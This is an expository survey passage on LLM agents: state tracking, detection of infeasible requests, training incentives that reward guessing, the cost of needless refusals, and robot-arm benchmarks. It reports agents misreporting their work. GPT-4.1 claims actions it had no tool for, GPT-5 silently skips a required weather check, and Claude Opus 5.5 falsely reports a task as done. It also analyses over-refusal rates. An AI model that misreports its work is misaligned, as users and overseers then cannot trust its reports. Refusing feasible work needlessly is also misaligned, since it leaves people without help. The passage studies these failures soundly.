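I think they dismiss the missing checks too quickly. The planners received a full description of the starting state, while an agent that never asked for the state had only the overview's summary and whatever it looked up about single objects. The summary contains everything the agent needs in the published server example, but if it leaves something out in other tasks, the agents that never checked started with less information than the planners.

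The commitment explanation fits some of the results by problem type. Success fell most sharply in Blocksworld, from 30.2% to 7.3%, where moving one block can get in the way of the next goal and planning ahead matters a lot. It fell least in the ball-carrying tasks, from 46.4% to 37.5%, where the same few actions repeat. But the study never required agents to write a plan first or to check the state before every action, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

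The kitchen experiments hint that regular checks would help, because GPT-5.4 almost stopped attempting impossible steps once it received an update after every action. The updates aren't the only difference from the October study, since GPT-5.4 is a much newer model and its mistakes didn't end the run. Still, the agents in the October study would probably have tried to power off a busy server less often if they had been shown the server's load just before acting.

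### A critic with the same blind spot

One of the three agent designs added a critic, a second call to the same model that read the history and approved or rejected each proposed action. Impossible actions still ended 66% of episodes, compared with 67% without the critic. The agents also ran out of tool calls in 15% of episodes, compared with 0.6% without the critic, because each rejected proposal used one up. GPT-4o-mini solved no tasks with the critic.

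The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not query the state. If the agent last looked at the hospital five actions ago and has since lost track of which beds are dirty, the critic has to reconstruct the beds from the same five actions, using the same model, and may well make the same mistake. Its prompt probably didn't help either. It included a question about whether the move was safe and valid, but it was mostly about how to treat repeated errors and had no instruction to work out the current state. The result is therefore weaker evidence against critics in general than against this one.

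The third design, Reflexion, kept a memory of lessons from earlier errors. It could learn only from badly formed calls, such as a misspelt object name, because an impossible action ended the episode before the agent could use any lesson. Reflexion did no better than ReAct.

### Too many facts to track

If agents fail because they can't keep an accurate record of the world, giving them more facts to track should make them fail more often. Song and Cai (2026) tested this in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*. Their main environment is a puzzle in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. They varied the number of things to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of preconditions that tie each subgoal to the current state (1, 2, 4 or 6). They ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with up to 40 steps per run.

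The agent keeps a written record of the world's state. One model call reads the record and chooses an action, a second updates the record from the new observation, and a third checks the action but can't block it. The simulator stores the true state, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's record after every step.

The main model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It succeeded every time with 5 facts and never with 20 or more. At 10 facts, its success rate fell as the researchers added preconditions. Success also fell in two other environments, but at different combinations of facts and preconditions. When the agent navigated between locked rooms, adding either facts or preconditions lowered its success rate. When it called software tools that depended on each other's outputs, adding preconditions lowered its success rate even at 5 facts.

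A finer scan, with one precondition per subgoal, estimated the number of facts at which each model's success gives way:

| Model | Facts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |

GPT-4o-mini came first, ahead of the larger GPT-4o and the more recent Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't support Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models cope with more facts. The estimates describe each model inside this particular agent, with its particular format for the record, and a model that handles the format well may do better than a more capable one. Song and Cai didn't test any of the leading models of 2026, so we don't know those models' limits.

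The number of steps also matters, but it doesn't predict difficulty well by itself. In the October study, package deliveries had by far the longest solutions, with up to 63 actions, but the models wrote valid plans for them exactly as often as for Blocksworld, where solutions need at most 14.

### The record fails before the actions do

Song and Cai also checked whether agents in failed runs lost track of the state before first trying an impossible action. They counted an agent as having lost track when agreement between its record and the true state, averaged over a few steps, first fell below one half. This happened before the first impossible action in 71% to 78% of failed runs, depending on the model and environment. Both happened at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the impossible action came first in at most 3%. The median gap was two steps.

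The decline shows in the average accuracy of the record just before the first impossible action, here in the puzzle:

| Model | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | At the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 68% | 51% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 73% | 57% | 44% |

An agent with an inaccurate record of the world can still act successfully for a while because each action depends on only a few facts. For example, a robot that has lost track of every cupboard in the kitchen can still put down the bowl it is holding.

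The study's design makes this order, in which the record fails before the agent tries something impossible, more likely to appear. The agent chooses its actions by reading the record, so the opposite order would require it to misread an accurate record or misapply a rule. The count also includes only runs in which both failures happened. It therefore leaves out some of the clearest counterexamples, runs in which the agent tried something impossible and its record never failed. Between 61 and 88 runs remained for each combination of model and environment.

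Correcting the record just before the impossible action would be a better test. If the agent then chose a possible action, the false record would have been the cause. Without that experiment, the order of events is good evidence that a false record predicts the failure, but weaker evidence that it causes the failure.

### Valid actions on a false picture

The same two researchers followed agents over longer runs and more varied tasks. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, reconstruct the state that an agent's log implies and compare it with the true one, component by component. The components include progress on the task, beliefs about the environment and the current plan. Their error measure is

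e = √(Σ ωₖdₖ²)

where dₖ is the difference in component k and the weights ωₖ add up to 1. Accuracy is F = 1 − e. They then subtract F from L, which is 1 if the agent's current action is valid and 0 if it isn't. A large gap means that the agent is acting validly on a false picture.

Suppose two components count equally, and the agent has one entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Then e = √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so F is about 0.29, which is lower than the 0.5 that a simple share of correct facts would give. If the agent's next action is valid, the gap is 0.71.

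On an airline's customer-service tasks, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68. On GAIA, a test of general research questions, it reached 0.857 at the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. The GAIA figure is harder to interpret because the test supplies only a final answer to compare against. A low score midway may mean only that the agent hasn't found the answer yet, not that it believes something false.

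Errors also came in bursts. In customer-service tasks for a shop, a model that treated errors as independent, with the same average rate, produced fewer clusters, and fewer long clusters, than occurred. A model in which an error makes another likely at the next step fitted better. The bursts are another reason to distrust the simple formula for long runs.

In a simulated household, by contrast, agents rarely kept a wrong picture of the world. They abandoned a wrong picture with probability 0.97, but they also abandoned a correct one with probability 0.82. Because both seem unstable, a single check may catch a mistake that would soon have disappeared, or miss one that is about to begin. The paper does not name a model when describing its experiments, so it is hard to say how far these figures apply to current agents.

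### Is it a phase transition?

Song and Cai compare the sudden loss of success to water boiling. Water looks much the same at 90°C and 99°C, but a small further increase makes it boil. They count a drop as a cliff if success falls by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings, and several drops meet this threshold.

A smooth process can pass it too. Suppose that one mistake ruins a run and that the chance of a mistake at each step grows with the fourth power of the number of facts s:

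p = 0.0005 × (s ÷ 5)⁴

These numbers are invented, but they contain no threshold of any kind. Over 40 steps, the chance of success is (1 − p)⁴⁰:

| Facts | Chance of a mistake per step | Success over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 73% |
| 20 | 12.8% | 0.4% |

Success falls by 72 points between 10 and 20 facts, but the decline would be steady, with success at 51% for 12 facts, 29% for 14 and 12% for 16. It looks sudden because the number of facts doubles at each setting and because 40 chances are multiplied together. A finer scan that reports where success crosses a threshold wouldn't show whether the decline is sudden, since every falling curve crosses the threshold somewhere.

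The way the environment was chosen also made a sharp drop more likely. The researchers tried several candidates and would use one in their main tests only if success fell by at least 20 points between neighbouring settings for both models. Only the puzzle met all their criteria.

In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, and certain quantities follow characteristic power laws near it. Song and Cai did not look for either property, and they say they use the term only for the pattern on their grid. Their later paper is more cautious and concludes that the evidence does not support "a universal or sharply defined critical regime". When they injected errors on purpose, the amount injected predicted failure almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Signs of strain that arose naturally in the shop tasks scored only 0.616,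 and task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

The data show that success can drop steeply over a fairly small range of facts, but not that the drop is a phase transition. The difference matters to anyone building an agent, because with a true threshold the agent would be safe below a certain number of facts, whereas on a smooth curve every added fact makes it somewhat less reliable.

### Following familiar sequences

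An agent might also attempt an impossible action because it continues a sequence common in its training text without checking the current state. Recipes often go from "open the fridge" to "take the eggs" and rarely mention whether the cook's hands are full, so an agent following that pattern might try to take the eggs when it has no free hand.

The October study offers little support for this. If the models relied mostly on familiar sequences, the two invented kinds of problem, the server and hospital tasks, should have been harder than the three that planning researchers have published for decades. With complete plans, the server tasks were the easiest, at 55.7%, and the hospital tasks the hardest, at 27.6%. This isn't a strong test, because the action names kept their ordinary meanings and the models know something about servers and hospitals from other text.

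The earlier experiments with replaced names suggest that older models rely on familiar words and that Gemini 3.1 Pro does so much less. HalluWorld's tests with permanent gates suggest that models may fall back on a usual rule when the stated one is unusual. But both findings concern planning or prediction, not acting. To test whether the explanation holds for acting, an experiment would have to give agents two environments with the same structure, one where the usual sequence of actions works and one where it fails.

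### What one pass through a transformer can track

The last explanation is mathematical. Current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer history gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. Some kinds of tracking seem to need more consecutive steps as the history grows, so a single pass through the layers can't do them when the history is long enough.

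The standard example has five objects in a row, ABCDE, and two actions: swap the first two objects, or move the first object to the end. Swap, move and swap give BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB. The task is to give the order of the objects after n actions. The hard part is combining a long series of changes. Storing the order takes little memory, because there are only 120 possibilities. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026), which recasts the problem as a robot watching objects change places, notes that seven bits are enough.

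*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal limit, which Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023. The result assumes a transformer with a fixed number of layers, an input of length at most polynomial in n, and about log n bits of numerical precision. A circuit in the class TC⁰ can compute anything that such a transformer computes in one pass. These circuits have fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates.

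Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object problem is complete for NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If a TC⁰ circuit could solve the problem, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) still treat it as a conjecture in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. If the conjecture is true, no fixed transformer can track the five objects through sequences of every length in a single pass. *M²RNN* (2026) extends this conclusion to following chess games and running programs, but it leaves out the conjecture, which makes the conclusion sound more certain than it is.

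Many kinds of tracking are not subject to this limit. For example, a TC⁰ circuit can work out whether a light is on after n presses of its switch, because this depends only on whether n is even or odd. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) gives the general rule that the problem stays within TC⁰ when the changes form what mathematicians call a solvable group. Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements, taken together, do not form a solvable group.

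### Writing the state down

The limit applies to a single pass, but a model that writes intermediate steps makes a new pass for every token. If it writes down the arrangement after each action, it only has to work out one small change at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites proofs that writing a number of steps proportional to n is enough to solve problems as hard as tracking the five objects.

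Very short notes don't help in the same way. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a model whose notes grow only as log n stays within TC⁰, provided each step is a TC⁰ computation. With two symbols and a length of log₂ n, there are only n possible notes, and a circuit can check them all in parallel.

He and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers, most with four layers. They used the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Models that learned to write the running result solved sequences of every tested length, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had never written any steps did well on short sequences but failed on longer ones, though models with more layers handled longer sequences before failing.

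### Does the limit explain the agents' errors?

The theorem probably explains few of these errors, because it concerns sequences of unlimited length and the agents in the October study took 5.8 actions on average. Those agents also wrote a thought before every tool call, so they had room to record the state. Song and Cai's agent had to keep a written record and update it after each action, and the agent still failed with 20 facts.

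The tasks were also of an easier kind because, under rules like those for the kitchen robot, each action gives a fact a fixed new value. Taking the egg, for example, puts it in the hand, whatever happened before. To locate the egg, a model needs to find only the last action that moved it, which a circuit of fixed depth can do. Rearranging objects is harder because where an object ends up depends on where it was. An agent would come closer to this harder case if it swapped the names of five files hundreds of times without keeping notes, but even then it could tell which was which by looking at the files.

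A model can fail to learn a task that falls within the limit. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers to test seven theories of what transformers can do, and no theory predicted all the successes and failures. For example, TC⁰ circuits can tell odd from even, but the small transformers trained on this task failed to fit their own training examples. The researchers attribute this failure to training, since a transformer that solves the task could exist. Predictions that a task would be hard were more reliable than predictions that it would be easy.

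In runs this short, the better-supported explanations are that agents rarely check the state and that their records of it become less reliable as the number of facts grows. These two problems may compound each other, because an agent with a poor record would benefit most from checking but has no particular reason to check if it doesn't know the record is poor.

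## Do agents notice when a request cannot be carried out?

Agents often attempt impossible requests, and how often depends on what makes the request impossible. With room to reason, GPT-5.5 recognised all 14 unsolvable mazes in one test. When GPT-5 acted as a car's voice assistant and something essential to a request was missing, it admitted this on all three attempts in only 60% of cases.

An infeasible task is one that no sequence of possible actions can complete. The kitchen robot could face at least three kinds:

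- The object is absent: someone asks for a whisk, but the kitchen has none.
- A tool or fact is missing: someone wants the egg boiled for exactly six minutes, but the robot has no timer.
- No sequence works: someone wants the robot to hold the egg with the fridge closed.

In the last example, the egg, the hand and the fridge are all present, but the robot can take the egg only while the fridge is open, and it needs an empty hand to close the fridge. It could free its hand by putting the egg in the bowl, but its rules include no action for taking the egg out again.

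An agent can find out that there is no whisk by reading a list of objects. To realise that it needs a timer, it has to work out what the task depends on. To reject the request about the egg and the fridge, it needs a reason why every possible sequence of actions fails.

### Requests for things that aren't there

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, took household instructions from Embodied Agent Interface and made them disagree with the scene. The model reads an instruction and a list of the objects present, then writes the goals that a planner would pursue, such as having the soap inside the washing machine. The researchers created 2,574 mismatched prompts in four ways:

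| Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Mention an absent object in passing | "Be sure not to bump into the printer", in a room without one | The original goals |
| Rename objects in the scene | The instruction says "bucket" and the scene lists a "pail" | The original goals, with the new names |
| Remove an object the task needs | Put the books in a carton, with no books in the scene | No goals |
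| Swap in an unrelated scene | Load the washing machine, in a scene with a table, a cupboard and a plate | No goals |

They tested 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their main measure is the share of objects in the model's goals that don't exist in the scene. These are some of the results from VirtualHome, one of the two simulators:

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Absent object mentioned | Objects renamed | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
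|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 31.0% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 22.6% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Large | 1.6% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 21.1% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 19.7% | 48.6% | 40.2% | 37.6% | 57.1% |

The paper's headline claim is that the mismatches raise hallucination rates "up to 40×" compared with the unchanged prompts. The percentages are a better guide than the multiple, because most rates on the unchanged prompts are below 5%, and a small difference in such a low starting rate can change the multiple greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose 72-fold, from 0.5% to 36.0%, while the rate for the last model in the table only tripled but ended up much higher.

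Some of the errors are also harmless. In the printer example, the model added the goal of not touching the printer, which a robot always meets in a room without one. A model that writes "bucket" for an object listed as "pail" has identified the right object, although a planner that matches names exactly would still fail. The cases with removed objects and unrelated scenes are better evidence of whether models recognise infeasible tasks.

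Models sometimes invented states as well as objects. When one model was told to arrange the chairs and set the table, it gave a chair the goal state "ARRANGED". The simulator only allows a chair to be clean, free, grabbed or occupied, so no action could meet that goal.

A model can avoid mentioning absent objects without refusing the task. Among answers for unrelated scenes that mentioned no absent objects, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many declined the task or gave no goals. The share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17% for Mistral Large. In many of the other answers, the model substituted a different action. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, one model turned on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up and chose to pick up some trousers instead.

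When the only problem was a missing object that the task needed, the five models in this comparison refused or gave no goals in 3% to 20% of their answers. These figures may understate how well the models did, because every partial plan was counted as a failure, and a user who has run out of soap might still want the dirty clothes put in the machine.

Reasoning didn't reliably help. With an unrelated scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 18.4% without reasoning to 36.0% with it. The written reasoning of two smaller models shows how this can happen. They noticed that the washing machine wasn't on the list, then decided that the task implied there was one and carried on.

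Feedback worked better when it was specific. Three small models mentioned 66% to 71% of the absent objects when given an unrelated scene. A general message that the answer didn't fit the scene lowered the rate to between 55% and 61%. A message naming the absent objects lowered it to between 25% and 42%, but a program must already have detected the problem to name them.

### A car without a route finder

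Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, tested missing tools and facts with a simulated in-car assistant. It has 58 tools, for tasks such as finding routes, opening windows and sending email, and must follow 19 rules. Another language model plays the driver. The test has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 with a missing capability and 50 with an ambiguous request. (The public version now has 254 tasks in total, according to *Policy as Code* (2026).)

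For the missing-capability tasks, the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or part of its output. If the driver asks for the fastest route to Paris and the route finder has been removed, the assistant passes only by admitting that it can't find one. The ambiguous requests are feasible, but the assistant lacks a fact, such as which of several routes to Paris the driver prefers. It must first look for the answer in sources such as the driver's stored preferences, and it fails if it guesses or asks a question it could have answered itself.

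Kirmayr and colleagues ran every task three times with each of 11 models, testing one of them both with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of tasks that some of the models passed at least once and every time:

| Model | Ordinary, every time | Missing capability, at least once | Missing capability, every time | Ambiguous, at least once | Ambiguous, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
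| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 71% | 48% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 82% | 60% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 81% | 57% | 70% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 59% | 75% | 41% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 45% | 31% | 46% | 22% |

GPT-5 passed 60% of the missing-capability tasks in all three runs, 22% in only one or two, and 18% in none. Its success rate on a single run was 74%. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have passed only 41% of the tasks every time and 98% at least once. GPT-5 is therefore much less likely to report some missing capabilities than others. Skill at ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee skill at these, since Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than GPT-5 on ordinary tasks but much worse on the missing-capability ones.

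The researchers read two models' failures in detail. In about 40% of its failures, GPT-4.1 claimed to have done something it had no tool for. GPT-5 more often left something out, in about 70% of its failures. For example, the rules require a weather check before the assistant opens the sunroof, and when GPT-5 couldn't make the check, it didn't tell the driver.

The simulated driver also made mistakes. GPT-5 was run five times on each task, and on 8 of the 90 missing-capability tasks it missed a perfect record only because of the driver's errors. The true rates of consistent success are therefore probably somewhat higher than the table suggests.

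Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, separated causes that CAR-bench mixes. They made 100 planning tasks unsolvable in four ways each and recorded how often models refused:

| Model | Conflicting requirements | Missing tool | Missing information | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 75% | 40% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 65% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 16% | 19% | 53% |
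| GPT-4o | 78% | 30% | 39% | 64% |

The models did fairly well when the instructions contradicted themselves, since both halves of the contradiction were in the text. When a fact was missing, nothing in the text pointed to the gap, and the models often filled it with an assumption. Newer models still have this weakness in some settings. GPT-5.5, for example, got 23.1% of HalluWorld's unanswerable questions about terminal recordings wrong.

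### Tasks with no valid plan

In 2024, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* tested o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, each made impossible by a condition added to its goal. For instance, a goal that requires the red block to be on the blue one becomes impossible if it also requires the blue block to be on the red one. The model recognised 27% of the tasks as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19% and wrote a full plan for the other 54%. Earlier models had generally recognised none.

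The wording of the prompt may have lowered the 27% figure. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an earlier paper on o1, prints the prompt for such tasks, which asks for a plan that satisfies the goal and tells the model to provide only a sequence of actions. A model that explained why no plan existed would have broken that instruction. Some of the empty plans, which the researchers counted as wrong, may have been attempts to follow it.

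Models that don't reason at length still do badly: the four older ones in the October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues detected 8.9% of unsolvable tasks. The newest results for reasoning models come from mazes. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path to a treasure. The answer form has a field for whether a path exists, so a model can report an impossible maze without breaking any instruction. One group of 14 mazes has no path, and this is how many of them each model got right:

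| Model | No reasoning | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 11 | 7 |

Across all 28 mazes without a path in the main set, GPT-5.4 wrongly reported one in 25 cases without reasoning and in 6 with medium reasoning. (The paper's overall accuracy figure leaves room for at most 5, but the improvement is large either way.)

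A model can also miss an impossibility because it misreads the picture. Claude Opus 4.6 read one nine-by-nine maze as eleven by eleven, put the walls in the wrong places and found a 14-step path that ran through real walls. Its search may have been correct for the maze it described.

These results are much better than o1-preview's, but part of the difference could come from the task. To show that a maze has no path, a model can list every square reachable from the start and check that the treasure isn't among them. A 13-by-13 maze has only 169 squares, while ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements. For a large planning task, a model would usually need an argument that rules out whole groups of plans at once, as with the egg and the fridge.

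Failing to find a path does not show that none exists. On ten larger mazes, GPT-5.5 correctly identified all three with no path, but it also wrongly reported no path in one whose shortest path was 41 steps. Rodríguez Salgado attributes such errors to searches that exceed the model's token limit.

### Does training reward an attempt?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation based on how developers train and grade models. It starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that, even if the text contains no errors,

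error rate ≥ 2 × m − v − δ

Here m is how often the model, used as a classifier, would mistake a valid statement for an invalid one or the reverse. v is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For a birthday that follows no pattern and never appears in the text, m is near one half and v is tiny, so a well-calibrated model will nearly always get it wrong.

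Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. A model with probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing never costs it anything. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing pays only when

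p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the field's main tests to stop penalising models for abstaining, because a few separate tests of hallucination won't outweigh the rest.

The same incentive affects agents. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench, which tests fixing software bugs, among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Giving that credit may not be enough for agents, though. If every task in a test has a solution, "this can't be done" is always the wrong answer, even if the test gives credit for an honest "I don't know". An agent can learn to recognise infeasible tasks from such scores only if the test includes some.

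*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a reply from November 2026, points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes but don't separate them experimentally. A model may be unable to retrieve a fact, or it may have learned that admitting this isn't rewarded. The reply proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest response differs. The paper presents this as a complement to the earlier argument rather than a correction.

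*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive is clearest in multiple-choice tests, where a random guess can be correct. A random sequence of actions almost never completes a task, and an attempt at an infeasible task can't succeed. The habit of attempting everything would therefore have to carry over from tasks where attempts can succeed. The paper cites one sign of this, a finding by Yin that links reward training on maths answers to invented tool use.

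*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This supports the incentive account, but only for question answering, and changing the reward could reduce wrong answers even if the original incentives didn't cause them.

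The maze results suggest that inability matters too. GPT-5.4 recognised far more of the impossible mazes with reasoning on than with it off. Its training was the same in both cases, so a habit of attempting everything can't explain the difference by itself. Incentives are a more plausible explanation for the models that noticed the missing washing machine and planned to use it anyway, or for GPT-5's failure to mention the weather check, because in those cases the relevant fact was easy to find and the failure came afterwards.

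### The cost of refusing too much

An agent's detection rate for infeasible tasks means little without its rate of needless refusals, because an agent that refused everything would detect every infeasible task. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview never called a solvable task impossible. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, it recognised 16% of the unsolvable tasks and wrongly rejected 11.5% of the solvable ones.

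Most real requests are probably feasible, so needless refusals would outnumber correct ones even though those two rates look nearly balanced. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are infeasible. At o1-preview's rates with random names, the agent would correctly refuse 16 of those and needlessly refuse about 104 of the other 900. Only 13% of its refusals would be right, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

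Most of the other agents have the opposite problem and refuse far too rarely. In the October study, only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks ended with a claim that no plan existed. In tests by Sun and colleagues where a tool broke but a substitute was available, at most 2% of responses were refusals. These agents could refuse much more often before needless refusals became their main problem.

How readily an agent should refuse depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If a failed file search would only return "not found", the agent may as well try it. A robot that can't see a whisk should look in the drawers before reporting that there isn't one. But an assistant that can't check the weather should say so before it opens the sunroof, so the driver can look at the sky and decide.

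## How well do current agents handle physics when they control robots?

The best general-purpose models can now move a robot arm well enough to finish many tasks, but they often can't work out why an attempt failed. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 simulated tasks built around hidden facts that an agent usually has to discover by touching things. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and 86.7% within three attempts. On a set of the harder tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered from 43% of its failures when the only feedback was that it had failed, and from 93% when the researchers told it the cause.

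### From camera images to movements

In the kitchen example, "take egg" was a single action. A real arm needs positions in space, and some agents now supply these themselves. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, used a typical arrangement:

1. The model receives the task, one picture from a fixed camera, one from a camera on the robot's wrist, and 12 numbers that describe the gripper's position, angle and fingers.
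2. It replies with a target, such as a point 10 centimetres above the table with the fingers open, and a note explaining the choice.
3. An ordinary program divides the path into small steps, and the arm carries out 20 of them a second.
4. The model receives new pictures and numbers and chooses again, up to 80 times.

The model gets no list of objects or their positions, so it has to use 2D images to judge how far away a cup is. It also wasn't trained for this robot, whereas most robot policies learn from recordings of robot movements. In older systems such as SayCan (covered in a later section), a language model chose among ready-made skills.

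*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with 40 trained policies on the 42 simulated tasks of RoboDojo, a public robot benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 22.48% over 2,100 trials, and the best trained policy had 19.34%. The older GPT-5.5 had 0.88% with the same controls. The comparison slightly favours the language models because they also received a written description of each task and how it was scored.

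GPT-6 Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on understanding an instruction. It succeeded on 31.0% of the open-ended tasks, compared with 2.1% for the best trained policy. On tasks that need precision, the best trained policy did better, succeeding on 16.8% compared with GPT-6 Astra's 4.0%.

### Slips and traps

Xie and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a failed movement. In a slip, the approach is sound but the movement is slightly off, as when the fingers close beside an object. In a trap, the approach rests on a wrong physical assumption. For example, one of their tasks has a key that turns only counterclockwise, and most agents try clockwise first.

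Repetition helps with slips because the next movement may be more accurate. If a grasp misses 40% of the time by chance, at least one of three tries will work 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But turning the key clockwise three times will never open the lock. The agent expects the turn to change "locked" to "unlocked", but the transition function γ produces no such change in this state. An agent that mistakes the trap for a slip may adjust its grip and then turn the key the same way again.

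### Forty tasks with hidden traps

All of LEAF's tasks use a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper at a table. Of the 40 tasks, 34 have a single main trap, and the other six combine three. The single traps fall into five groups:

- movement offsets, such as a gripper that always lands a fixed distance from its target
- disturbed scenes, such as a bottle that knocks over its neighbour when the robot lifts it
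- blocked approaches, such as a card too thin to pinch while it lies flat
- hidden geometry, such as a transparent lid or a false bottom
- hidden physics, such as a card with a weight inside one end

Each task comes in three versions, for 120 versions in total. A script written with knowledge of the trap completed every version, so all of them are solvable. A script that used the ordinary approach fell into the trap.

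An agent has up to three attempts at each task. It learns whether it succeeded only after it declares an attempt finished or runs out of time. In 34 tasks, the scene then resets with the same trap in place, but the agent remembers what happened. In the other six, the agent continues from the scene as it left it.

| Model | First attempt | Within three attempts | Hidden geometry, first attempt | Hidden physics, first attempt |
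|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67% to 100% of first attempts in the other three groups. The difference between the two models is not statistically significant. The geometry scores come from only 15 versions, so a score of 20% is three successes.

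The agents made and then repaired an error in most of their successful first attempts (87% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Opus 5.5).

A higher score after three attempts could just mean that the agent had more chances to avoid a slip. Xie and colleagues therefore gave some of the retries to fresh agents with no memory of the first attempt. These are the results for the 34 tasks that reset:

| Model | First attempt | Three attempts, no memory | Three attempts, with memory |
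|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

Trying again raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 17 points, and remembering earlier attempts raised it by about 24 more. Agents can therefore learn from a failure without anyone explaining it.

A further test compared how much different records of a failed attempt help an agent on a later try. Opus 5.5 failed 57 of these first attempts. Fresh agents solved 14 of the 57 with no record, 22 with the old camera pictures, and 29 with both the pictures and the robot's reports of its position. The original agent, which also kept its commands and reasoning, solved 36. Some traps barely show in a picture but appear in the position reports, because the arm stops short of where it should be.

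### A lid the cameras barely show

In one of the geometry tasks, the robot must put two red cubes into a red box and two blue cubes into a blue box, which is covered by an almost invisible lid. Xie and colleagues traced three runs of Opus 5.5 on the same version of the task.

In the first run, the agent wrote a small program to find the cubes by colour, moved all four and incorrectly reported success. The red cubes were in their box, but the blue ones were lying on the lid.

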